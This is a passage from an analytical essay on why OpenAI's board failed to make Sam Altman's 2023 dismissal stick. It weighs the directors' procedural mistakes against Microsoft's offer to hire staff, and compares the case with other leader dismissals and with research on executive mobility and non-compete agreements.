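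Toner's evidence is probably more important than Sutskever's change of sides, which got more attention. Four directors remained after the dismissal. If the voting rule in the 2016 bylaws still applied, three of them had to agree to bring Altman back, so Sutskever and D'Angelo would have needed Toner or McCauley.

Both witnesses had reasons to tell the story as they did. Toner's account puts less blame on her own planning, and Sutskever's presents him as the company's rescuer. He also still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

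### What the directors got wrong

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted in a hurry. They had not warned "key stakeholders", made a full inquiry or let Altman answer their concerns. It also found that they had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the board's statement, quoted by Good Morning America, the directors had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and "did not anticipate that its actions would destabilize the Company". OODA Loop (2024) reports that Bret Taylor said the review had also concluded that they acted in good faith.

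OpenAI did not publish WilmerHale's full report, and the board that commissioned it had already taken Altman back. McCauley testified that she had doubted whether Taylor could be impartial about Altman. But the directors' own testimony supports the criticisms of the process, so those criticisms do not depend on WilmerHale. Field and Lopatto report in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Toner's deposition showed the directors had not heard Altman's or Brockman's side, looked at their personnel files or consulted Microsoft, other investors or customers.

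In his deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said more bluntly that the process was "rushed" because the board was "inexperienced" in "board matters". Yet he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He was waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened after several directors left in quick succession. He seems to have thought much harder about how to win the vote than about what would happen afterwards.

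He also misjudged his colleagues. He testified that he had not expected the employees "to feel strongly either way". This was a serious mistake for someone who had worked with them for years, and the three outside directors had fewer chances to notice it.

The evidence had weaknesses too. At the outside directors' request, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most of its screenshots came from Murati. He passed on what she told him about Altman's and Brockman's earlier jobs without checking it with the people involved. "It didn't occur to me," he said. The memo suggested colleagues the directors might interview, but he did not recall any discussion of interviewing them. He said he had since learned the importance of first-hand knowledge, and that second-hand knowledge should be "an invitation for further investigation".

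The staff had not seen the memo, so its weaknesses cannot have caused their anger. But those weaknesses may help explain why the directors said so little in public. Publishing accusations they had not checked would have been risky, and the screenshots could have exposed Murati as a source just when the directors needed her to run the company. The directors were also following legal advice.

They did have specific complaints. McCauley confirmed six in her deposition, according to Heath:

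- Altman had dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board.
- He had wrongly told the directors that OpenAI's internal safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4.
- He had not told them about a test of GPT-4 in India that went ahead without a safety review.
- He had not told them in advance about the launch of ChatGPT.
- He had falsely claimed that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board.
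- He had misreported the legal department's advice on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, needed a safety review.

Three of the six concern safety reviews, although Taylor said the board's concerns were not about product safety. Both can be true if the directors objected to being misled about the reviews rather than to the products.

Publishing the list might not have won the staff over. Toner said in 2024 that Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each incident, and that the directors stopped believing him only after years of these explanations (Fortune, 2024). Altman, who testified that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", could have answered the six points one at a time. Still, a list would have given employees something to weigh against their loyalty to him. Two months after the dismissal, Foley & Lardner still described the reasons for the clash as "speculative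 and vague".

The board's silence also turned managers against it. At one meeting, Murati and other executives said they would quit unless the directors explained the dismissal or resigned within 30 minutes, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

### Why they kept it secret

The directors planned the dismissal in secret because they thought Altman would stop them if he found out. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three outside directors, in a disappearing email. He testified that if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman would have done everything he could to undermine the board before it reached a vote.

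They had some grounds for this. Toner testified in her deposition that Altman suggested in April 2023 that D'Angelo leave the board over a conflict of interest, which she thought was an excuse. In October, she published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. She said Altman then lied to other directors to try to get her removed. Sutskever agreed that the paper was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and said he had at one point supported her removal. The dismissal needed four of six votes, so Altman could have prevented it by changing one director's mind.

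The need for secrecy explains why nobody warned Altman, and perhaps why Microsoft heard only minutes before he did. But that need ended at noon on Friday. The directors could have spent the preceding weeks quietly checking the memo and preparing a fuller statement for the 2 p.m. staff meeting. They could also have arranged for a director to call Nadella just after noon and explain the decision.

### What else could the board have done?

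The directors first planned for Murati to run the company. She had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, so they may have assumed that she would defend their decision. Instead she wanted them to "legitimize" it first. Field, in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, quotes Toner's complaint that Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought that Murati's own support would make the decision legitimate.

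Murati, by contrast, testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field report earlier in *All of the updates*. By the end of the weekend she had rehired Altman and was texting him about how to get him reinstated.

The board's mistake was to make Murati interim chief executive at less than a day's notice without making sure that she would stand by the dismissal in front of the staff. The directors could hardly have kept her once she was working to reverse their decision, though critics count her quick replacement with Emmett Shear among the board's mistakes. The staff also complained about the replacement in their letter, which Murati was the first to sign.

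The directors also considered handing OpenAI's leadership to Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. Sutskever testified that the two companies discussed a merger that would do this on the Saturday or Sunday, but he did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. He recalled a call on which Anthropic's leaders, including its chief executive, Dario Amodei, were excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles. The talks ended very soon afterwards. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal, but recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner testified that the directors had also discussed making Amodei OpenAI's chief executive, which she thought was "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options".

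The merger with Anthropic was the only alternative that could have replaced many departing researchers, because Anthropic already had people who knew how to train the most advanced models. But it might have driven more of OpenAI's staff away, and Microsoft could probably have vetoed it under its investment agreement. Appointing Amodei without a merger might have avoided the veto, but he would still have needed OpenAI's staff to work for him.

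The board's last option was to let the company fail. Sutskever described a meeting at which the executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. He recalled Toner answering that it would be consistent with the mission, and thought she had put it "even more directly than that". When OpenAI's lawyer asked whether he agreed with her, Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which he would, but at the time his answer was "definitely 'No'".

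Toner's position made sense for a charity's director as long as the work would stop when the company did, though her remark must have sounded to the executives as if she did not care what happened to the company. Microsoft's offer made it unlikely that the work would stop, which probably explains how she could defend the company's destruction and also testify that the offer had changed her calculation.

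### What changed after the offer?

Friday's resignations showed that the dismissal alone was enough to start a revolt. Nadella testified that it began with "a bunch of people leaving", who then started "talking about creating a new company". So the staff were already thinking of leaving together before he announced the new team.

The directors were also already discussing Altman's return. On Sunday evening, Altman texted Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", presumably a new set of directors. He also complained that the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". But he and Nadella had told D'Angelo that the proposal did not work and that they needed to start preparing for "plan b". This plan was probably the Microsoft subsidiary. If so, at least one director had some warning of it before the public did.

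The directors still refused. When Altman asked Murati whether things were going well or badly, she answered, "Directionally very bad", and told him that the directors wanted a new chief executive that night. Field dates this exchange to about 2:30 on Monday morning, but by that time in San Francisco, Nadella had already publicly welcomed Shear. The time is probably from another time zone, which would put the exchange before Nadella's announcement.

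During the same 14 hours of messages, Altman asked whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter. Murati replied that it "wouldn't matter", because the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and only wanted to keep Altman's "hand" off AGI. If this exchange also came before Microsoft announced its offer, the staff had begun a letter without waiting for that offer, and the threat of mass resignation had not yet moved the board. But Murati was on Altman's side by then and may have exaggerated the directors' stubbornness.

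Early on Monday, she texted Scott that they were "close to having the board resign". "For real this time?" he asked. She said it seemed so, because Sutskever had signed the petition. By that evening more than 700 employees had signed too, and Microsoft had assured them all of jobs.

The offer's effect is hard to separate from everything else that happened between Sunday night and Tuesday. Sutskever had changed sides, the merger talks had failed, and the directors had lost Murati's support. But the revolt had not forced the directors to give in before Microsoft announced its offer.

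### What if one of the causes had been missing?

Suppose first that the directors had made the same mistakes but Microsoft had not offered anyone a job. The staff would still have been angry and would still have had a tender offer to lose. Altman could have started a company, but it would have struggled to find enough computers, so Toner and McCauley would have had less reason to fear that the whole team would regroup quickly elsewhere. Altman seems unlikely to have returned within five days, though he might still have come back in December if resignations and worried investors had worn the directors down. The dismissal would have had perhaps about an even chance of lasting.

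Suppose Microsoft had made the same offer but the directors had prepared properly. They would have checked the memo and explained the dismissal with examples, and Murati would have told the staff she supported it. Some researchers would probably still have resigned, and the threat to the tender offer would have kept many others on Altman's side. But it is hard to imagine 97% of the employees signing a letter against a chief technology officer who was asking them to stay. The dismissal would probably have survived, though OpenAI might have lost a large group of researchers to Microsoft.

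If the directors had prepared well and Microsoft had made no offer, the dismissal would very likely have lasted. Altman would have been a well-connected founder starting a new company with perhaps a few dozen former colleagues.

These guesses suggest that the mistakes mattered somewhat more than the offer. The mistakes also made the offer more likely. Nadella made it because he expected staff to leave in large numbers and because the directors had given him no clear reason to take their side. But the offer better explains why the board gave way so quickly, and why even directors who were prepared to see the company fail agreed to take Altman back.

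### Was the revolt a healthy check on the board?

Some of those involved saw the outcome as a success. They thought the directors had made a bad decision in a bad way, and that the staff had corrected it before it destroyed the company. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published while the dispute was still going, said the board had "effectively ended OpenAI as we know it". No shareholders could vote the directors out, and state officials could hardly have acted within a week, but the employees could act that quickly. They also knew Altman and the company's work better than the outside directors did. Sutskever recalled seeing one of them, McCauley, at OpenAI's offices only about as often as there were board meetings.

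A threat to resign is also a fairly mild form of power. Nobody had to keep working for OpenAI, and the directors could still refuse the staff's demands. A board has good reason to reconsider a decision if almost everyone in the organisation would rather leave than accept it.

One reply is that the staff were not neutral, because many stood to gain from the tender offer, and Thrive had suggested within hours of the dismissal that it would complete the purchase only if Altman came back. If employees can overrule the board by threatening to leave, people with a lot of money at risk get the final say over directors who were supposed to put the mission first.

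The financial argument doesn't explain everyone's actions. Sutskever had about $4 billion in vested equity in November 2023, according to Heath, but he still voted for the dismissal and later testified that he had not been worried about losing the equity. The researchers who resigned on Friday left before Microsoft promised to replace their equity. Money probably explains the number of signatures on the letter better than it explains these early resignations.

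The employees' lack of information is a more serious objection. They could not judge whether Altman had misled the board about safety reviews, because hardly any of them knew that this was one of the accusations. Their letter was good evidence that they distrusted the directors and wanted Altman back, but not that the directors were wrong about him. The directors were largely to blame for the employees' ignorance, since they had not told the staff what they knew.

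The revolt also gave Microsoft a say in who would oversee the charity. GeekWire describes Nadella's objections to possible directors as "something closer to a shadow veto". He testified that he had suggested mostly business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". The outgoing board made the appointments and kept D'Angelo, so Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, overstated Microsoft's role when he argued that a company with a duty to maximise profit had in effect chosen the directors of a nonprofit. But OpenAI's main supplier still vetted possible directors, which the employees had not requested when they asked for a more competent board.

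## What happened when other companies dismissed leaders with loyal teams?

The OpenAI board's mistakes and Microsoft's offer came so close together that it is hard to tell from that case alone how much each mattered. Other companies have dismissed leaders with loyal followers, and some of those companies prepared better or faced no rival employer. In most of the cases below, the dismissal held, although the company often lost a great deal.

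Some of these leaders held different jobs from Altman's. Maurice Saatchi and Steve Jobs were chairmen, Jeffrey Gundlach ran investments, and Barret Zoph ran technology. Chief executives, rather than boards, dismissed Gundlach and Zoph. But anyone who dismisses a popular leader has to estimate how much of the company will leave too.

### Companies that lost people and carried on

The board of Saatchi & Saatchi, the London advertising group, sacked its chairman and co-founder, Maurice Saatchi, on 16 December 1994. The group's large shareholders had wanted him gone. The Independent's *Saatchi to be stripped of name* reports that the shares had lost 97% of their value since 1987, and that institutional shareholders began to feel his time was up after he won an open fight with his chief executive, Charles Scott, in March 1994. Rajan and Zingales used Saatchi's departure to explain why people follow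 a leader out of a firm.

John and Forrest Mars, who controlled the confectionery company, had warned the agency in writing that they might withdraw their business if Saatchi left, Marketing Week's *Zenith regains 5m from Mars* (1995) reports. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sacked Saatchi Brothers May Start Own Ad Agency* says Scott reportedly believed that losing Mars, British Airways and Mirror Group to a rival would make little difference.

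Within a month of Maurice Saatchi's dismissal, three of the company's most senior executives resigned, complaining of "power politics" by big shareholders, according to The Independent's *Saatchi in crisis as top trio quit*. One of them, Jeremy Sinclair, had been acting chairman since the dismissal. All three joined the new agency that Saatchi was setting up with his own money. The Independent's *What a week it was for ... Maurice Saatchi* counts seven resignations in all. British Airways, Mirror Group and the electrical retailer Dixons also ended their accounts, and The Media Leader reported that the company's shares fell 10.5p to 97p, about a tenth, after two of those clients left. British Airways later gave its £60 million account to the new agency, Hotten reported in *The Independent*.

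Mars left too. Scott cut jobs and admitted that he would not have needed to if Mars had stayed. But the group still employed 11,000 people worldwide, and most of them had no reason to follow a chairman they seldom met. Marketing Week's *Tempestuous times fail to knock Saatchi from top agency position* (1995) estimates the billings of six departed clients, meaning what they spent on advertising through the agency, at £149 million. But the London agency's total billings rose 5% to £309 million in the year to September 1995, and it remained the largest agency in Britain.

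That figure understates the damage. It covers a year that began before the dismissal, so it probably includes some spending by clients who later left, and the agency also had a full year's work from the new National Lottery. Still, Saatchi & Saatchi survived losing business worth almost half of its annual British billings, and its former chairman did not come back.

TCW, an investment manager in Los Angeles, lost a larger part of its key team but had replacements ready. On 4 December 2009, chief executive Marc Stern dismissed Gundlach, the chief investment officer and a well-known bond fund manager. The same day, TCW agreed to buy Metropolitan West (MetWest), a rival bond manager, and put MetWest's staff in charge of Gundlach's funds. The Los Angeles Times' *Internal breakup at TCW gets ugly* called the dismissal a pre-emptive strike, because TCW said Gundlach had threatened to leave and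 take key colleagues with him.

Gundlach said that TCW had "inappropriately ousted" him. According to InvestmentNews' *TCW fund assets double to $40B since Gundlach's departure*, he thought TCW wanted to avoid paying him, while TCW accused him of plotting to steal its trade secrets for a firm of his own. The two sides then sued each other.

Gundlach set up DoubleLine Capital within days. Oaktree, another Los Angeles investment firm, provided back-office support and took a minority stake, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jeffrey Gundlach to launch new investment firm*. Fourteen portfolio managers and traders followed him the morning after his dismissal, and the number eventually reached 45, according to Institutional Investor. Nearly two-thirds of his team had left within about two weeks.

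TCW had planned for departures but expected fewer than it got. Notes shown at a later trial record a meeting about dismissing Gundlach on 27 August, more than three months before the dismissal. One of the planners had studied how likely the staff were to leave, and Institutional Investor calls the study "dead wrong". But a TCW spokeswoman told the Los Angeles Times, in *More brain drain from TCW* (2009), that the firm had "fully expected some resignations", so nearly 30 MetWest professionals had joined it on the day of the dismissal. TCW could survive underestimating how many staff would follow Gundlach because the MetWest team could run the funds however many left.

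Clients also had to decide whether to follow Gundlach. He had overseen more than 60% of TCW's $110 billion, or at least $66 billion. Clients had withdrawn about $25 billion by February 2010, according to the Los Angeles Times' *TCW clients pulled $25 billion after firm fired star bond manager* (2010). Even if all of it came from funds he had overseen, more than 60% of the money in those funds stayed. MetWest brought in about $31 billion, more than clients had withdrawn, but TCW had to pay for MetWest.

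Seven months after the dismissal, Stern told the Los Angeles Times that he had no regrets but admitted that TCW had been lucky to find MetWest (*TCW under pressure to perform after split*). A few years later TCW managed $128 billion, including MetWest's assets, and DoubleLine managed $35 billion. If Gundlach really was about to leave, TCW would have lost him and much of his team anyway, at a time he chose, and the dismissal cost it much less than the withdrawals imply.

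Apple lost fewer people. In May 1985 its board backed the chief executive, John Sculley, in removing Steve Jobs, a co-founder, from the Macintosh division. Jobs remained chairman but had nothing to run. He resigned in September and took five colleagues to a new computer company, NeXT, which he at first paid for himself. Apple sued over the departures. Jobs told *Newsweek* that a $2 billion company with more than 4,300 people ought to be able to compete with six. Apple settled the suit within months.

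Apple managed without Steve Jobs for a while. Its sales stayed at about $1.9 billion in 1986 and its profit rose from $61 million to $154 million, while NeXT, Jobs's new company, took three years to present its first computer. But by late 1996 Apple was losing money and needed a modern operating system. It bought NeXT for about $400 million, largely to get one, and Jobs was soon running Apple. This does not prove the board was wrong in 1985, since Jobs came back with eleven more years of experience, but it shows that a company can manage for years without a leader it dismissed and later need him.

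### A reversal without a rival employer

Market Basket, a New England supermarket chain, is the only one of these companies besides OpenAI that took its leader back within weeks. Two branches of the Demoulas family owned the chain, which had 71 stores and about 25,000 employees in 2014. The branch led by Arthur S. Demoulas held 50.5% of the shares and controlled the board. In June that year, the board dismissed the president, Arthur T. Demoulas, a cousin from the other branch. Many employees admired him for generous pay and profit-sharing.

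In July, office staff, warehouse workers and drivers stopped supplying the stores. They had no union, and the company dismissed eight organisers, but the protests grew. Shelves emptied and customers boycotted the chain, some taping receipts from its competitors to the store windows. At the end of August, after six weeks of protest, the majority owners agreed to sell their shares to Arthur T. for more than $1.5 billion, and he went back to work.

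No other supermarket had offered to hire the workforce, but the employees did not need an offer because they could do enormous harm without resigning. A supermarket loses money on the first day that its lorries stop, and its customers can shop elsewhere that afternoon. If OpenAI's researchers had stopped work, the main effect would have been on the next model, so they had to threaten to leave for good to frighten the board quickly. Microsoft's offer helped them make that threat.

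The protesters put pressure on Market Basket's owners, but the owners also received a very large sum for selling their shares and giving up control of the board. OpenAI's directors had no shares to sell, so they could only hold out or give in.

Arthur T.'s employees did not prevent his second dismissal. By 2025 his three sisters together held most of the shares, and with their support the board suspended him and several close allies in May, then dismissed him in September. The stores stayed open, and nothing like the 2014 stoppage followed. The comparison is imperfect because much had changed in eleven years, including many of the staff. But the later board had the majority owners' support and had removed some likely organisers months before dismissing him.

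### A dismissal with a job already waiting

In January 2026 Mira Murati, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, dismissed Barret Zoph from Thinking Machines Lab, the AI start-up she had founded after leaving OpenAI. Zoph was a co-founder and the chief technology officer of the company, which investors had valued at about $12 billion. On 14 January Murati announced that the company had "parted ways" with him and named Soumith Chintala as his successor. Neowin's *Thinking Machines Lab CTO Barret Zoph returns to OpenAI in surprise move* reproduces her post.

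The same day, Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's products, announced that Zoph was returning to OpenAI with two colleagues, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that by Thursday two more researchers were leaving, at least one of them for OpenAI. Another co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had left for Meta the previous year.

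The two companies gave different accounts of the dismissal. Murati reportedly told her staff that she had dismissed Zoph for "unethical conduct". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI brings back three top researchers from Mira Murati's startup Thinking Machines*, a source told *WIRED* that Zoph had passed confidential information to competitors. Simo wrote to OpenAI's staff that Zoph had told Murati on Monday he was thinking of leaving, and that Murati had dismissed him on Wednesday. Simo added that OpenAI did not share Murati's concerns. Nobody has publicly proved the allegations against Zoph.

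Simo also said that the hiring had been "in the works for several weeks". A source quoted in *Inside OpenAI's Raid on Thinking Machines Lab*, a *WIRED* article, said that Murati dismissed Zoph before she knew he was going to OpenAI. Both statements could be true, because people negotiating a new job rarely tell their current employer.

Zoph may also have used the possibility of a job elsewhere to ask for more power. Newswav's *Co-founder of $12 billion AI startup fired after relationship with junior colleague*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says he and two others had asked Murati to give him more say over decisions. She asked in reply why he had not been doing his job in recent months, and dismissed him two days later. If OpenAI was already recruiting him, he could make that demand at little risk. The sequence fits the bargaining theory well, but there is no direct evidence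 that he mentioned an offer or that an offer prompted the demand.

Money probably mattered as much as loyalty to the people who left with Zoph. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that OpenAI was offering "insane packages", and suggested Simo also saw a chance to disrupt Murati's fundraising. Start-ups like hers could not match the cash larger laboratories paid, and may have struggled to get enough chips for research. Some of the people who left might have gone to OpenAI even if Zoph had stayed.

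The dismissal was not reversed, and any disruption to the fundraising was temporary. In March, Thinking Machines Lab (2026) announced an investment from Nvidia and a plan to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's computing systems. In July, the start-up released Inkling, the first model it had trained from scratch. *Thinking Machines Inkling* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company admitted the model was not the best available. By September, the company was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion at a valuation of at least $40 billion, with Nvidia supplying about half, according to *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026).

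Investors seem to have thought that the company's prospects did not depend on Zoph. But the company probably still had trouble keeping people. In November, Statsenko (2026), writing for the Russian business site RB.RU, reported that a third of the team had left, some of them for Meta. It is unclear where that figure came from or how many of the departures were related to Zoph. Zoph did not stay long at OpenAI either. In August, the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) reported that Google had hired him as a vice-president of research to work on its Gemini models.

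### Do people work as well after they move?

Research on Wall Street suggests that when a star changes employers, the new company does not gain everything the old one loses. Boris Groysberg of Harvard Business School and several colleagues studied securities analysts, who research companies and advise investors on their shares. Every year the magazine *Institutional Investor* asks fund managers to rank these analysts, so the researchers could compare each analyst's standing before and after a move. An early version of *Can They Take it with Them?* (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004) used a panel of analysts at investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

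Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008) found that star analysts' performance fell as soon as they changed employers and stayed lower for at least five years. In an earlier *Harvard Business Review* article on the same research, Groysberg, Nanda and Nitin Nohria described a sample of 1,052 star analysts at 78 banks and put the average fall in performance at about 20%.

The decline in performance varied widely with the kind of move. It was worst for analysts who went to a bank with weaker capabilities and for those who went alone. Analysts who moved between banks of equal quality did worse for only two years. Those who moved to a stronger bank, or who took teammates with them, had no significant short-term or long-term decline.

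The likely explanation is that part of what looks like individual talent comes from the people and systems around the analyst. This contradicts the common belief, described by Groysberg (2011), that knowledge workers own their means of production and can walk across the street to a competitor "without missing a beat". An analyst relies on assistants who know what to check, salespeople who know which clients to call, and the bank's own systems. An analyst who leaves alone has to replace all of these, while one who leaves with a team keeps some of them.

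This does not prove that moving with colleagues prevents the decline. Banks choose which teams to hire and would prefer those that work well, whose members might have kept their rankings even if the bank had split them up. The study may also have found no significant decline only because too few analysts moved in teams for it to detect a modest one. The rankings depend on fund managers' votes, so they measure reputation as well as research quality.

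The results also come from small groups in one profession. Analysts can take most of what they need in their heads, whereas AI researchers need a computing cluster, which they cannot take with them. But Microsoft was offering to hire all of Altman's colleagues and already owned a cluster. Those conditions are close to the ones in which Groysberg and his co-authors found no significant loss. Jobs was much closer to the opposite case, since he left Apple with five people and had to find a factory.

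A board that keeps most of a team can therefore also make the departing leader a weaker competitor. If only three of thirty people leave, the company keeps twenty-seven, and the three may do worse at their new employer than they did before. If twenty-five leave, the company loses most of the team, and those who left will probably be almost as effective as before.

### Why some dismissals held

The cases do not support the simple idea that a leader with somewhere good to go cannot be removed.

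| Dismissed leader | Where the leader could go | Who followed or protested | What the company could fall back on | Did the dismissal hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maurice Saatchi, 1994 | His own new agency | Seven executives and several large clients | A worldwide agency with 11,000 staff | Yes |
| Jeffrey Gundlach, 2009 | His own new firm, with Oaktree's support | 45 staff, including most of his team | MetWest's team, ready on the same day | Yes |
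| Steve Jobs, 1985 | His own new company | Five staff | Existing products and more than 4,300 staff | Yes, for over a decade |
| Arthur T. Demoulas, 2014 | No rival employer involved | Much of the workforce and many customers | Stores it could not supply | No |
| Barret Zoph, 2026 | OpenAI | At least two colleagues at once, others within days | A named successor, and later Nvidia's money | Yes |
| Sam Altman, 2023 | Microsoft | About 97% of staff signed a letter | A new chief executive with little support from staff | No |

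Gundlach and Zoph each had an excellent alternative to their old job, and their former companies carried on without them. Arthur T. Demoulas got his job back without needing an alternative. In both his case and OpenAI's, a large part of the workforce demanded the leader's return while still employed there, and could plausibly have stopped the company from operating.

An outside offer is most likely to reverse a dismissal in the days before employees accept it. Once Gundlach's colleagues had joined DoubleLine, they had no reason to campaign for his return to TCW, because their prospects now depended on his new firm. Their departure was expensive for TCW, but by then reinstating him would have done little to reduce the cost. Most of OpenAI's staff had not yet left, so its directors could still avoid losing them by reinstating Altman.

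Having a replacement team helps for the same reason. If the board with the 30% threshold in the earlier calculation can replace half of whatever leaves, its threshold rises to 60%, because losing 60% then means a net loss of only 30, plus 10 from the disruption. This ignores the price of the replacements, and TCW bought a whole company to get its own.

TCW's experience supports the view that OpenAI's directors might have succeeded if they had prepared better. Like Altman's team, Gundlach's had a new firm to join almost immediately, but TCW had prepared well and his dismissal stood. However, TCW could buy a similar bond manager a few miles away. OpenAI's directors could have found a comparable team only at a handful of competitors, and their weekend talks with Anthropic ended without a deal. TCW could also keep its clients without Oaktree's help, while OpenAI could not have trained its next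 model without Microsoft.

The two reversals also differ in who made the final decision. Market Basket's majority owners could have kept a damaged company, but they had a good offer for their shares. Saatchi & Saatchi's shareholders had no such offer, and their shares had already lost almost all their value under the man they wanted to remove. They were probably more willing than most owners to accept another bad year.

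Six cases are too few to show how often dismissals succeed, and these six are famous because something dramatic happened. When a board dismisses a chief executive and nobody follows, newspapers may cover it briefly and researchers rarely write about it. Counting only the well-known cases would therefore exaggerate how often staff leave with a dismissed leader. A better study would take every dismissal in an industry over ten or twenty years and record who left, where they went and how the company did afterwards.

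Even that study would miss some of the most relevant companies, because boards that expect a mass departure may decide not to dismiss anyone. The dismissals it covered would tend to involve leaders whom boards thought they could do without. A high success rate among them would therefore be weak evidence about a board whose chief executive could take nearly everyone.

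## How does the threat to leave protect a leader nobody has dismissed?

If boards avoid dismissals they expect to fail, the threat to leave may have most of its effect in companies where the board dismisses nobody.

### Dismissals that never happen

Suppose 100 boards want to replace their chief executives. In 60 of the companies, hardly anyone would follow the chief executive out, and in the other 40, most of the key staff would. If every board judges its position correctly, 60 dismiss their chief executives and 40 do nothing. A researcher who studies the 60 dismissals will find that none was reversed and few people left, and may conclude that boards worry too much about mass departures. This is a selection problem, because the 40 boards with good reason to worry are missing from the data.

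Counting the chief executives who keep their jobs doesn't show how many the threat to leave has protected, because most are probably doing well enough to deserve to stay. Directors also rarely announce that they have decided against a dismissal. Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal long before it seemed feasible, but this became public only through a lawsuit.

The leader may never have to threaten to leave. Directors who know that a rival would hire the whole research team can work out that dismissing the leader could mean losing the team.

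Economists have tried to get round this by inferring from how rarely boards dismiss executives what must be holding them back. They have also compared how boards behaved before and after legal changes that made it harder or easier for executives to leave.

### How much boards dislike dismissing people

About 2% of Fortune 500 chief executives are fired in an average year. Lucian Taylor, a finance professor at the University of Pennsylvania, gave this figure in *The Cost of Entrenchment* (The Fiscal Times, 2011), but said there was no benchmark for judging whether it was too low.

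*Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (Taylor, 2010) models a board that gradually learns how able its chief executive is and for which replacing that person is costly. The higher the cost, the worse a chief executive has to look before the board acts. Taylor looked for the cost that would make the model's boards dismiss chief executives as rarely as real boards do. He found that the average board behaves as if replacing its chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million.

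Some of this is a real cost to shareholders, such as severance pay. But Taylor estimated that most of it was "entrenchment", a reluctance to dismiss that does not reflect any loss to shareholders. Directors might, for example, be friends with the chief executive or dread the argument. He calculated that shareholder value would be 3% higher without entrenchment, other things being equal.

Taylor's estimate is some evidence against the idea that boards dismiss so few chief executives because they fear staff will leave. Such departures would cost shareholders money, and Taylor found that costs to shareholders were the smaller part of what deters boards. However, his estimate describes an average large company, where staff probably seldom follow a departing chief executive. If the cost to shareholders varies a lot between companies, the dismissals that took place were probably among the less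 costly ones. The model can show that boards hesitate far more than shareholders' interests seem to justify, but not what any particular board feared.

### What happens when leaving gets harder

A non-compete is a contract term that bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a time. *An Empirical Analysis of Noncompetition Clauses and Other Restrictive Postemployment Covenants* (Bishara, Martin and Thomas, 2015) found non-competes in 80% of 874 chief executives' contracts from 1996 to 2010, most often lasting one or two years. How far courts enforce them depends on the state. If being able to work elsewhere protects chief executives from dismissal, boards should be more likely to dismiss those whose non-competes keep them out of their own industry.

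Kini, Williams and Yin (2021), in *CEO Noncompete Agreements, Job Risk, and Compensation*, found that chief executives who had signed a non-compete were more likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. Omesh Kini told Nanavati (2018), in *What Do Non-Compete Agreements Cost CEOs?*, that dismissing even a bad chief executive can hurt a company if that person then helps a competitor. A non-compete reduces this danger, so the board can be stricter.

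In *Non-Competes in the Workplace* (2020), the transcript of a US Federal Trade Commission workshop, Ryan Williams described a study in which research assistants spent about two years reading 22 years of chief executives' contracts from 1,500 listed companies. About half of the chief executives had no formal employment contract. Among those with a contract, about 60% had a non-compete.

Companies and executives choose these terms, so a strict board might both insist on a non-compete and be quick to dismiss, in which case the contract would not be the cause of the dismissals. Kini and colleagues therefore looked at what changed within the same company when it gained or dropped a non-compete, and scored each state's law from 0 to 14 for how readily its courts enforced such terms. They found the effect mainly in states where a non-compete still binds a fired executive, as one would expect if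 their explanation is right. But Williams told the workshop that it was "not perfect identification", meaning that the method does not fully isolate the contract's effect.

*Enforceability of Noncompetition Agreements and Forced Turnovers of Chief Executive Officers* (2022) uses changes in state law, which are harder for any one company to choose. When a state made non-competes easier to enforce, boards there became more likely to force out their chief executives, and dismissals became more strongly linked to poor performance. The effect was larger in industries where competitors were more likely to poach staff. Investors also reacted more favourably to news of a departure, which suggests that most of the extra dismissals were good decisions.

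This is probably the best evidence that boards hold back because executives have outside options, but it does not show exactly which danger worried the boards. State laws on non-competes usually cover other employees too, so tighter enforcement may have reassured directors both that the chief executive would not join a rival and that the chief executive's colleagues would stay.

Legal changes that made leaving easier have helped executives. Some state courts used to accept the "inevitable disclosure" doctrine, which lets a company stop a former employee from joining a rival if the employee could hardly avoid using its trade secrets there. *CEO Bargaining Power and Compensation* (2022) found that chief executives' pay rose when courts rejected this doctrine, especially where the change most increased their freedom to move. The study concerns pay, so it cannot show whether chief executives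 also became harder to dismiss, but it supports the view that easier exits give them more bargaining power.

Managers can also cling to their jobs when they have nowhere else to work. *Non-Compete Agreements and the Market for Corporate Control* examined takeovers, after which the buyer often replaces the managers. When states enforced non-competes more strictly, companies received fewer takeover bids from within their own industry. The bids they did receive were more often hostile, offered higher premiums and were less likely to succeed. Managers presumably fought harder because they could not easily work for another company in the same business. A board might meet similar resistance from a chief executive with no alternative, who has a strong reason to fill the board with allies.

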